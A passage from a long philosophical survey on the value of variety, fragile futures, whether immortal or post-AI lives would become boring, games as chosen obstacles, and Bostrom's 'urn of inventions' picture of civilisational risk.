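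Within one life, this discount may count boredom twice. If the tenth hearing of a song gives less pleasure than the first, a hedonist already counts it for less. The discount makes a separate difference only if the tenth hearing feels exactly as good as the first, perhaps because the listener has forgotten the other nine. *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that amnesia is frightening partly because people who can't remember an experience will just repeat it, which seems less valuable than having a new one. A hedonist would reply that the forgetful listener loses nothing.

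Anyone using the discount must also decide which differences make an experience new rather than a repeat, as with novelty search. If changing the colour of the wallpaper were enough, a society could repeat the same evening millions of times with different wallpaper and count each one at full value.

### Whether a second person's joy counts for less

If two women who never meet hear the same joke on the same day and enjoy it in exactly the same way, the joy is equally good for each of them, so the second woman's seems to count in full. A discount for repetition within one life affects only someone who has already had the experience, but a discount across lives would count a person's joy for less because a stranger had it first.

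*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2017) considers an extreme version of this case. If technology could run the same conscious life *N* times, would that be *N* times as valuable as running it once, or about equally valuable? *Duplicating the Universe* (Schwitzgebel 2015) considers a duplicate of the whole universe, which might double the total goodness, add nothing, or add something but less than the first.

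The suggestion that a duplicate experience adds nothing is hard to accept when the experience is painful. If someone copies a brain in agony, there seem to be two agonies, and making the copy seems seriously wrong. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences. If he is right, that removes one reason for giving the second experience no weight, though it doesn't settle how much weight it should get.

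The main argument for a discount between persons is that, without one, standard theories of population ethics favour filling the future with copies. On these theories, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find whichever few kinds of being yield the most value per unit and make identical copies of them, which people sometimes call tiling the universe with hedonium. *The Saturation View* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, calls this problem the Monoculture Recommendation. It contrasts the copies with a vast population of very good lives that differ in personality, interests and accomplishments. Many people would probably prefer the varied population, as with the two versions of Muzak and Potatoes.

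In the philosopher William MacAskill's rough description of the saturation view, the value a life adds depends on how well it goes and how many similar lives already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less, so their total value approaches a limit. But *The Saturation View* does not treat copies as worthless, and two identical people in bliss are supposed to be much better than one.

That is possible if the discount is slow. At a rate of 0.9, the hundredth person to enjoy the joke would count about 0.00003 times as much as the first, which is absurd. At a rate of 0.999999, the first hundred people would count almost fully, and the limit would be a million instead of 10. A slow discount barely affects choices among people alive today, because their lives differ anyway, but it could still make a galaxy of clones worth much less than a galaxy of different people.

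One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects to any limit, arguing that an impartial observer of the universe would be glad of each new happy person, however many similar ones there were. The reader also asks why value should not keep growing slowly, like a logarithm, and notes that this would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. In a discussion of *The Saturation View*, others suspect that people value variety only because it usually helps them explore and learn.

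A less troubling option is to count every person's well-being in full and add a bonus for each different kind of life. *Population ethics and the value of variety* asks readers to compare ten happy people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different. If each person counts for 1 and each kind of life adds 0.5, the first group scores 10.5 and the second 15. This rule favours variety without discounting anyone's well-being, but anyone who uses it has to accept that variety is good apart from any benefit to people.

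Whichever version people choose, the discount should probably not apply to suffering. If it did, at a rate of 0.9, a million identical torments would count as at most ten times as bad as one.

### Losing most of the value through one mistake

Well-being and variety may be only two of many things that a good future needs. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the value of the future may depend on many factors multiplied together, so that one serious mistake could remove most of that value. In their example, a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal if diversity matters. A future of diverse but engineered drones could also fall short, even if they were happy.

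In one illustration from *No Easy Eutopia*, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would lift the product to about 0.64, thirty times as much.

A second illustration multiplies five random factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034. So in this model, three-quarters of futures have less than about 7% of the value of an exceptionally good one.

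A society's members would find some of its mistakes hard to notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people with great freedom, many cultures to choose from and continuing scientific progress. It resembles a much larger Pala, and its people would have little to complain about. But it might still be wrong about how many people there should be, how to treat digital minds, or what makes a life go well. There may be no safe choice on the last point. If only conscious pleasure matters, the society is wasting resources that could have supported machines in constant bliss, but building those machines instead would be a waste if knowledge and friendship matter.

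These claims depend on a particular way of measuring value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give near-term extinction a value of 0 and an exceptionally good future a value of 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if having it for certain would be worse than an even chance of extinction or the exceptionally good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is probably a mistake to value the common-sense utopia well above 0.5, even though few people would trade it for a coin toss that might kill everybody.

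### Fussy and easygoing views

They call a moral view fussy if it counts only a narrow range of futures as nearly the best, and easygoing if it counts many different futures as nearly the best. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, whether or not there is a limit to how good things can get.

If value has no upper limit, it may grow in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than typical ones, so a civilisation would have to use nearly everything in nearly the best way to come close to the maximum.

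If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it does little in practice to make the target easier to hit. The universe probably contains so much else of value that even the best human future adds a tiny amount to it, and over such a small range, a curve that flattens out is nearly straight.

The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters a lot whether we combine good and bad things into one total or keep two. Suppose an amount *x* of good or bad has a weight of *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), which approaches 1 as *x* grows but never reaches it. Compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad.

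| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| One total: subtract, then apply the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Two totals: apply the limit to each, then subtract | 0.41 | 0.83 |

If good and bad are totalled separately, more good things can't make up for even a little suffering once the good total is close to its limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, in a civilisation spread across all the stars it could reach, using one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things could prevent a mostly great future. Someone who discounts repeated joys but counts all suffering in full should expect a similar result.

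Combining happiness and misery into a single total does produce an easygoing view. But a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal misery would then cancel out, and, strangely, adding one happy solar system would turn the whole from worthless into mostly great.

### Criticism of the fragile future

The product model may lead to conclusions that are too strong. If ten factors each score 0.1, the future is worth one ten-billionth of the ideal. Raising one factor to 1 would make the future ten times better, but still worth only a billionth of the ideal. Protecting variety would then achieve almost nothing in absolute terms unless people also solved most of the other problems. It could matter a great deal if there were only a few factors, or if the others had already gone well.

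The factors may not be independent either. A society that reasons carefully about animal suffering may also reason carefully about digital minds. If the five factors in the random model always had equal scores, the average product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, even though each factor's average would stay the same. Improving how a society makes decisions might therefore do more than improving any one outcome.

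Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably gets better even if it never finds the island. He points out that Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves expect the island to be hard to reach, and he cites the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the nearest improvement and the ideal can lie in opposite directions. A contented society like the Pod might have to become less happy for a while before it could become like Pala, and it might get stuck halfway.

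Moorhouse replies that he hopes the two approaches usually recommend the same things, such as preventing a few people from gaining all the power. He adds that a gamble with the highest expected value may still be wrong to take. He also warns against taking "near zero" to mean "worthless". A future might achieve a hundred-thousandth of what was possible and still contain far more joy and discovery than all of history so far.

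### Quiet values

All the rules so far use fixed weights, but Bostrom thinks the right weights depend on circumstances. In his interview for Clearer Thinking, he compares what he calls quiet values to stars, which the sun hides during the day. These values include honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. Urgent needs, such as preventing pain and fighting injustice, obscure them in the same way. If people met all of those needs, Bostrom thinks it would be appropriate to give the quiet values more weight.

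Bostrom doesn't put interestingness on this list, but it fits well with the aesthetic reasons he mentions. A government might use a *w* of 0.05 during a famine, which would favour the Pod on the made-up scores, and 0.3 once everyone was secure, which would favour Pala. Bostrom might not want the weight to rise very far, since he also says that plain pleasure, though intellectually trite, might be the most important single thing in a utopia.

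Multiplying the two scores gives a similar result without changing the weights. Raising well-being from 2 to 12 multiplies a world's total score by six, but raising it from 80 to 90 increases the total by only an eighth. So the happier people already are, the stronger the case for putting additional effort into interestingness instead.

It is unclear how much suffering must end before a society turns to the quiet values. If even one person in pain is enough to postpone them, a large society may never get to them. If it is enough for most people to be comfortable, the society may start to enjoy its sophistication while a minority still suffers. A floor on well-being would help, because a society could give more weight to interestingness only in choices that leave nobody below it.

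Waiting also risks permanent losses. A poor country may reasonably spend its money on clinics and let a dying language disappear, but its richer descendants can't get the language back. If people expect to care more about such things later, they have some reason to preserve them now, at least when doing so costs very little, as with a few recordings and a dictionary.

### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

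Most people don't know how much weight to give interestingness. A person might be 51% confident that only well-being matters and 49% confident that only interestingness does. If she followed the more likely view, she would choose the Pod. That seems rash, because Pala is only 10 points worse on the first view and 70 points better on the second.

She could instead average the two views' scores, weighted by her confidence in each view. This is a weighted sum with a *w* of 0.49, and it gives Pala about 78 points and the Pod and Westeros about 48 each. But the average assumes that a point of well-being matters as much as a point of interestingness. If a point of interestingness mattered ten times as much, Westeros would come first and Pala second. Neither view includes an exchange rate between the two, so she has to get one from somewhere else.

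Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on this. They compare a cautious option, which has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among three views: that value has no limits, that it has limits in both directions, and that only the value of good things has a limit.

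| Way of comparing the three views | Result |
|---|---|
| Assume that all agree on the gap between extinction and the best feasible future | Cautious option far better; ambitious option much worse than extinction |
| Adjust the views so that the values they give to possible futures vary equally | Cautious option slightly better |
| Compare the views in pairs, matching them where they seem to agree | Ambitious option far better |

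Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first method implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. By the first method, people should then have given the view without limits less than a billionth of its former influence on choices whose effects hadn't changed. The other two methods are more plausible but give different answers, so they draw no firm conclusion about which option is best.

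### Dividing resources between views

People could give each view a share of the resources instead of calculating an average, so nobody would need an exchange rate between the two kinds of value. Someone who thought the two views were equally likely to be right could devote half of a galaxy to bliss and half to interestingness, and groups who disagreed could do the same.

Dividing the galaxy crudely can be wasteful, however. If half of it becomes like the Pod and half like Westeros, the averages are 46 for well-being and 50 for interestingness. Making the whole galaxy like Pala gives 80 and 75, which is better on both. The two sides should therefore look for a joint plan before they split anything, and use equal shares mainly as a fallback if talks fail.

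Dividing resources works best when one side needs only a small share. Suppose one group wants as much bliss as possible, while another wants variety and places little value on repeats. If the second group received 1% of 20 billion galaxies, it would have 200 million in which to try different ways of living. That might give it most of what it cared about, and the first group would lose only 1% of what it wanted.

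Such a deal can't satisfy people who object to what happens in someone else's share. A person who thinks slavery is intolerable won't accept it in one galaxy just because the others are free. Any fair division therefore has to apply the well-being floor everywhere, including in the share of those who would rather have Westeros. A group could also demand a larger share by threatening to create something the others hate. In the discussion with Moorhouse, participants mention that such threats could destroy much of the value that trade would otherwise bring.

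## Whether a mature civilisation runs out of interesting things

A society that wants to be interesting could run out of interesting things once it is technologically mature, because people might live for thousands of years and machines might already have made most of the important discoveries. Philosophers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether one endless life would have to become tedious.

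### Williams on living forever

In Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case*, Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that keeps her 37 years old for another 300 years. By then she finds her life dull and empty, so she refuses the next dose and soon dies. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought her decision was reasonable and that anyone who lived long enough would end up in her position.

Williams separated two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as wanting oxygen, matter to a person only if she is going to be alive anyway. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or watch her children grow up, give her a reason to stay alive. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument roughly like this:

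1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. After that, she will either be intolerably bored or have completely new categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she has no reason to go on living.
4. If all her desires are new, her character will have changed so much that she has no reason now to want that future.
5. So she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

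To support the fourth step, Pereira and Timmerman borrow a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but she would come to hate her favourite sports, love music she now despises and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. This is a guess, and someone who hesitated might well still take the treatment.

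Many critics reject the first step. Someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, because other people keep writing them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and seems unlikely ever to know everything or tire of learning. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that a desire can lose its appeal without being satisfied. A visitor to the galaxy's museums who had seen billions of great paintings could still find one she had not seen, but it might not be new in a way that interested her.

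The philosopher John Martin Fischer answers that some pleasures are repeatable if people space them out. A favourite song soon becomes unbearable on a loop, but a person might enjoy it every few months indefinitely. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) argue more generally that immortality need not be boring. They also think it absurd that after enough close friendships, one more would add nothing to a person's life.

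Forgetting might help too. Christopher Belshaw points out that a person is bored by her twentieth *Hamlet* partly because she remembers the other nineteen. Immortal people with ordinary memories could reread the same novels forever. Roy Perrett finds this prospect "nauseating", because a person who keeps forgetting what she has achieved makes no lasting progress.

The fourth step seems weaker than the first. *The (un)desirability of immortality* gives the example of one of its two authors, who as a child wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher did. His desires changed completely, but he surely had reason to want to grow up. Williams's defenders can say that people sometimes change for the worse, and that becoming a political extremist slowly is no better than becoming one overnight. But that is a reason to avoid particular futures, not every future in which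 one's interests have changed.

Williams also seems to ask too much of an endless life. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's objection that Williams wanted boredom to be "unthinkable" in such a life, though nobody demands this of an ordinary one. Gorman concludes that even the best version of the argument supports only the weaker claim that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is much safer if a person can choose to stop living, as Elina did, and a mature civilisation could presumably allow that.

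### Feeling bored and being boring

Elina's society could not change how she felt about her life. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that a solved world could change how people feel, because human nature would be malleable. A treatment might make Elina as fascinated by breakfast at 300 as she was by anything at 20. Bostrom therefore treats subjective boredom as an engineering problem, and asks instead whether life would still be objectively interesting, however people felt about it.

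Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, is an extreme example. He lives as software and has modified himself to be completely absorbed by whatever vocation he currently has. He has written over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Now he carves table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. Peer isn't bored, but his work looks extremely boring from outside.

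A hedonist would find nothing wrong with Peer's life. On Besser's view, which makes interest a quality of experience, his carving seems to have the same value as anyone else's absorbed work. Anyone who does find something wrong with his life has to think that interest also depends on the activity, or that being fascinated by the 162,329th table leg is a kind of mistake.

The investor Steve Jurvetson objects to the timing of Bostrom's solution. In a review on steve.blog (2024), he argues that people will have to deal with advanced AI long before anyone can edit a human brain that precisely, because human trials would be slow. If he is right, there could be generations who no longer need to work but can still get bored.

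### A moment, a life and a civilisation

Bostrom's answer to the objective question depends on how much time and how many people we consider. A single afternoon in a solved world could be at least as interesting as one now. Machines could write a new play for that afternoon, and people could appreciate it with enhanced minds.

Keeping a whole life interesting is harder. Bostrom concedes to his fictional students that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby with a xylophone learns that hitting things in order makes a tune, and few adults learn anything that changes their understanding as much. Adults think about more sophisticated things, which may partly compensate. But Bostrom expects that in a very long life, each extra year would soon add less and less interest. For example, someone might get all she could from Shakespeare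 within a few decades.

Other pleasures last better. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's remark that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. The number continues Peer's count of table legs. Tea is a good example of Fischer's repeatable pleasures. It supports the claim that a very long life could stay pleasant, but not that it could stay interesting, since hardly anybody drinks tea for its interest.

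A further problem is that a civilisation can make each of its largest discoveries, such as the law of gravity, only once. Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the development of superintelligence and might stay extremely high for a decade or so. It would then gradually fall well below its level in even the more stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries might all have been made.

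A civilisation could have nothing important left to discover and still be full of people finding things out. A baby born ten thousand years after the last great discovery would still have a first xylophone. An exciting decade might also be a bad time to live, since, as Bostrom says, "interesting times" are often horrible for the people in them. How much his forecast matters therefore depends on whether we care about the history of the civilisation or the lives of its members.

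He imagines the long period afterwards as a kaleidoscope rather than a rut, with new patterns forming indefinitely from the same pieces and rules. Someone watching would keep seeing new patterns but would soon have nothing left to learn about how kaleidoscopes work.

### Do ideas run out?

Jurvetson calls the forecast "patently false". He argues that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so the supply grows faster than anyone can use it. Ten ideas can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. He adds that the only way to learn what some processes, such as evolution, will produce is to run something equally complex.

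This shows that novelty need not run out, but most new combinations are of little interest. Combining a soup recipe with the rules of cricket, for example, may produce something new without teaching anyone much. Bostrom can accept that discoveries go on forever, because he claims only that they become less important.

Bostrom expects each discovery to matter less than the last, but whether a civilisation nearly runs out of important ones depends on how fast their importance falls. Suppose the first discovery has an importance of 1. If each later one is half as important as the one before, the total never reaches 2, and the first few dozen discoveries account for almost all of it. If instead the second is worth one-half, the third one-third, the fourth one-quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, reaching about 14 after a million discoveries. Nobody knows which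 pattern, if either, real discoveries follow.

Other reviewers question the standard itself. In his *Book Review*, the blogger Bayesian Investor says the chapters on interestingness mainly convinced him that he was confused about which kind he valued. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, that future people won't share the values of rich Western academics. Bostrom says little, for example, about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars, all of which have mattered greatly to people in the past. Hammerton is more sympathetic. He accepts that AI-designed challenges, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose, would satisfy some people, but expects others to keep asking what the point is.

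### Yudkowsky's reply: minds can grow

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer alters his own mind so that he enjoys carving table legs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI since the 1990s, finds this horrifying. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he asks whether someone could really run out of better things to do. He calls the supply of worthwhile challenges Fun Space, and his main example of a challenge is the Rubik's Cube.

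A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions. Someone who solved one every second would need about a hundred times the age of the universe to solve them all. But a beginner runs out of things to learn from the cube very quickly. While solving her first one, she discovers that a sequence of turns can move a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. She may also discover that some arrangements are impossible, because no sequence of turns can swap two pieces and change nothing else. Yudkowsky learned this as a boy, after months of failing to solve a cube that someone had taken apart and put back together wrongly.

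Learning is enjoyable, but it reduces what is left to learn. Once a person knows how to solve a Rubik's cube, solving a second one may still be fun, but it is less surprising, and even a larger cube teaches little that is as fundamental. In terms of compression progress, the method for solving the cube is the pattern to be discovered, and someone who already knows it can make hardly any further progress.

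Yudkowsky argues that as a mind learns, some problems become too easy to be interesting while others become solvable, so faster learners need not run out of interesting problems sooner. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would soon bore a person, but it can't understand the Rubik's Cube at all. Solving the cube, in turn, makes it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. If people could also enlarge their brains, they could work on problems that no human can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks they might have to move on after exploring only a tiny fraction of what interested them at each level of intelligence.

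He offers a cautious estimate of how many interesting things there would be. The number of problems a mind of size *N* can represent might grow like 2 to the power *N*. Even if the number worth solving grew only like *N*², he thinks there would be far more than anyone could get through.

That doesn't quite follow, because a larger mind also works faster. Doubling *N* would give someone four times as many worthwhile problems. These would last her twice as long if she also worked twice as fast, but only half as long if she worked eight times as fast. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if the supply of problems grows faster than the speed at which a mind solves them. The comparison between chimpanzees and people suggests that it does, but a comparison of two species is not much evidence. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, an earlier version of the argument, Yudkowsky (2002) admitted that he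 had no mathematical proof.

Mathematics offers a hint that deep problems never run out. The Busy Beaver problem asks for the longest time that a very simple computer with *n* internal states can run before it stops. For *n* from 1 to 4, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For 5 it is 47,176,870, which mathematicians suspected for decades but proved only in 2024. No single program can work out all the answers, so people can't solve the whole series by applying one method mechanically. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive, and he expects readers to doubt that they would enjoy spending eternity solving the problem for slightly larger values of *n*.

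In 2002 Yudkowsky had already asked whether abstract problems could hold anyone's attention for a million years. He suggested that people could attach existing emotions to new kinds of problem, so that they cared about each stage of a solution as well as the end. His proposal is closer to Peer's than it first appears, since both involve changing what a person enjoys, but Yudkowsky would attach the enjoyment only to activities that kept teaching the person something.

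Growth also raises Williams's worry about identity. A woman who enlarged her mind for a thousand years might care about nothing she cares about now. But she would have a reason for each change, as a child does when she gives up picture books for novels, and that seems very different from waking up after McMahan's treatment. However, one reader of *Complex Novelty* noted that a mind with finite memory can't keep having new experiences forever. It can be in only a limited number of states, so it would have to keep growing or eventually repeat itself.

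### Where novelty should be

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as a human quality whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. But people don't want everything in life to be new. They don't get bored with breathing, and it would be a disaster if a scientist got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence.

He suggests looking for novelty at the middle level of activity. Basic operations such as breathing or the firing of nerve cells are below this level and have to repeat, because everything else depends on them. Basic values and ways of thinking are above it and can stay the same, because they leave room for an immense variety of particular lives. The middle level consists of the games, stories and research projects that people should not repeat endlessly. Playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever would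 be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time.

The distinction also bears on whether intelligent beings would keep exploring. An AI that only wanted paperclips would look for better ways to make them until it expected further searching to use more resources than it saved, and then it would repeat the best known method. Yudkowsky concludes that people value novelty for its own sake, but that other intelligent beings need not. So a civilisation could become monotonous with plenty left to discover, if discoveries stopped being useful and nobody wanted them for any other reason.

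### Whose boredom is it?

In the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Many people seem happy to win in the same way year after year. When they want something new, such as a car or a promotion, Hanson thinks they often want the status it brings and don't expect to learn anything.

Yudkowsky replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. Successful people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema, but this shows only that they want some variety. A businessman who eats at different restaurants may learn very little from them, though Yudkowsky's theory says he should want to learn. The surveys by Oishi's team also give Hanson some support, since far more people chose a happy life than a psychologically rich one.

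Another commenter illustrated the objection with video games. Some people enjoy thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart*, while others need a new *Final Fantasy*, a series of long games with elaborate stories. People who want ever more complex challenges might also need ever more computing power, so the commenter asked whether it would be fair to split resources equally and let the *Mario Kart* players enjoy their share for longer. This seems reasonable, because the middle level would then be advice for people who get bored easily and wouldn't be imposed on anyone else.

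Several readers preferred a simpler explanation, that breathing isn't boring because people do it for the sake of something else. Players don't mind jumping thousands of times in *Super Mario Bros.* because it gets them to the end of the level. In a solved world, machines would do everything that needed doing, so fewer activities would be for the sake of anything else. If this explanation is right, tasks that people now tolerate might then become boring, and new puzzles couldn't fix that.

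### When the answer is already available

AI could spoil discovery even if there were always more to discover. Suppose a mathematician spends a year on a conjecture that an AI system proved the day before she started, and she can ask for the proof whenever she likes. She could learn as much from the problem as if it were still unsolved, but her work seems closer to homework than to research.

She could no longer be the first to know that the theorem was true, and her proof would not be useful, because anyone who needed it could get it from the machine. She could still understand why the theorem was true, which for some people is the main attraction. Students enjoy proving Pythagoras's theorem even though people have known it for over two thousand years. Peer made important contributions to group theory and didn't mind that no other mathematician would ever hear of them.

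Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish desires about one's own experiences from desires about other people and things, which helps to show who would be disappointed. If a machine ends malaria, a doctor who wanted the disease gone should be delighted, but one who wanted to end it herself has lost her chance. A scientist who wants to discover how the universe works probably has both kinds of desire. She might always have more to learn but nothing left to discover herself.

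Chances to be the first to discover something would become scarce even without AI. If a trillion people each wanted to make one original discovery in a thousand-year life, they would need a billion discoveries a year. A reader of *Complex Novelty* doubted that the universe contained enough natural problems for everyone, and thought that inventing problems just to have something to solve was no better than making table legs. The same reader worried that if technology could copy insights from one brain to another, learning that way would take no effort, and anyone who learned the old way would have to pretend that the technology did not exist.

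Bostrom sees a partial escape in subjects that keep changing. A painter of city life or a scientist who studies how cultures change will always have new material, unlike someone looking for timeless laws. But he adds that machines would also be much better than people at finding these new patterns, so they could still make the discoveries first.

### Forgetting, and choosing not to know

People could erase what they know and rediscover it. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* would be content to remove some of his memories and live through a simulation of the twenty-first century. Perrett's objection to Belshaw applies here, since a person who repeatedly rediscovers gravity makes no progress, although she may enjoy it as much each time.

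Simulated adventures also raise a problem of consent, because the person who chooses one may want different things from the person who suffers through it. In 2002 Yudkowsky imagined someone living through an episode of *The X-Files* as the FBI agent Scully, without remembering that it was a simulation. If Scully has a terrible time, she seems entitled to leave. But she doesn't know there is anywhere else to go, and if someone told her, she might not agree to have her old memories back.

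Having children avoids both difficulties, because children learn about gravity for the first time without anybody having to forget it. A civilisation that wanted discovery to continue could have new people instead of wiping the memories of old ones, though it would need more and more space if nobody died.

Not looking up an answer is milder than forgetting it. People do this when they avoid hearing the result of a match they plan to watch later. This works well for one match, but it would be much harder for a whole field of science, since a mathematician trying to prove a theorem would have to avoid everyone who had read the proof. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* suggests that people might go to places where nobody knows the answers, and could even have their intelligence reduced so that they didn't work them out too soon. Less drastically, a community of researchers could all agree not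 to ask the machines, and its members could still be the first among themselves to discover something.

### Games as chosen obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world would be left with games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Bostrom's golfer is playing a game in this sense, since she accepts the rule against carrying the ball only because there would be no game without it.

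This definition covers more than sport. Suits imagined a utopia where computers could answer any scientific question. Someone there who still wanted to do research could choose not to look up the answer, as someone doing a crossword ignores the solution. The mathematician's year of work could be a very good game in this sense.

Suits also saw why games might not satisfy her. His hero, a talking grasshopper, has a vision of people who can't bear to think they are only playing. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than computer-built ones, and that scientists need to solve the old problems again. Hammerton's unsatisfied readers might react similarly, because they want their efforts to matter and a game gives them only something difficult to do.

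Chess gives some reason for optimism. Computers have been better than the world champion since the late 1990s, yet people still play chess and watch the best humans play. But chess was a game before computers could play it, so the machines took little away from most players. Medicine and physics have always had other purposes, and people may find it harder to enjoy them as games.

Games also need some doubt about who will win. *Book Review* imagines a society that understands genetics and training so well that a computer can predict exactly how much each person can lift. Lifting would still be hard, but the result might depend mainly on who had missed a training session. Team sports should stay interesting for longer, since a gust of wind can change a match. If players could buy new bodies, the rules would also have to specify which bodies were allowed, and much of the competition might become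 arguments about the rules.

Bostrom suggests that people could create purposes for each other. One person might arrange to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a real reason to climb it. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. It also makes someone's well-being depend on a climb that might fail. Supporting a team in the World Cup gives people a similar purpose with less risk, because fans care about the result without anyone engineering their feelings.

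### Difficulty that can be switched off

Alan Watts's dreamer, who tires of pure pleasure and starts to want surprises, faces a more general version of the problem. A rule against carrying the golf ball to the hole would not satisfy him, because he would know he could change it. To be surprised, he has to make himself unable to interfere or forget that he can.

For many kinds of achievement this seems unnecessary. Climbers can already hire a helicopter up a mountain, and those who walk are still proud of themselves. The climb is just as steep when there is another way up. If anything, a climber who could go home at any moment needs more determination than one who has no choice.

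Difficulties are different when they are supposed to belong to someone else. In a solved world, people may never be able to save a loved one's life, because no loved one will be in danger. Yudkowsky considers letting people stay unhappy about certain things so that others can help them. But if a woman could switch off her unhappiness and doesn't, her husband may feel that he is working on an artificial problem. Yudkowsky would be willing to remove the part of the mind that makes avoidable difficulties seem unreal.

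It may seem inconsistent to let people edit out the feeling that a chosen difficulty is fake but object when Peer edits out his boredom with table legs. One possible answer is that only some feelings are mistaken. A climber who feels that her mountain is fake because she could have taken a helicopter is wrong. Someone who feels that his 162,329th table leg has nothing to teach him is probably right. On this view, the husband's case is doubtful, since his wife's unhappiness does continue only because she lets it.

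Some people will still want difficulty that they can't escape. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without rescue machines, where a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. *Book Review* asks what should happen if she lies there shouting that she has changed her mind. A society with a well-being floor would have to save her, and then every climber would know that rescue was coming. But if she had to wait ten years before trying the mountain again, she would still have a good reason to climb carefully.

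## Interesting pursuits that are dangerous

A climber who goes where no rescue machine can reach her mainly risks her own life for her own enjoyment, and she can stay home if the risk doesn't seem worth it. Her climbing partner has agreed to the same risk. Her children haven't agreed to it, and neither have the volunteers who may have to look for her, so few dangerous hobbies affect only the people who choose them. But most of the risk falls on the climbers themselves, so most societies let adults climb.

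A man who makes fireworks in his kitchen endangers neighbours who get nothing from his hobby. They can at least complain to him, move away or call the police.

An experiment that could end civilisation endangers everyone, including people who don't exist yet and so can't consent to it. If it does end civilisation, nobody is left to learn from the accident. If a thousand climbers each take a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, on average one dies, and the others can learn from what went wrong. But a civilisation that takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying itself a thousand times has only about a 37% chance of surviving.

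### The urn of inventions

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe compare human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (Bostrom, quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*).

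His main example, which the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* reproduces, is an alternative history in which the physicist Leo Szilard realises that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then ban all research in nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electricity. If that failed, factions might bomb each other until nobody could build another bomb from the scrap of the ruined cities. The economist Charles Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that real nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare. But the physicists who first studied the atom could not have known how hard a bomb would be to make.

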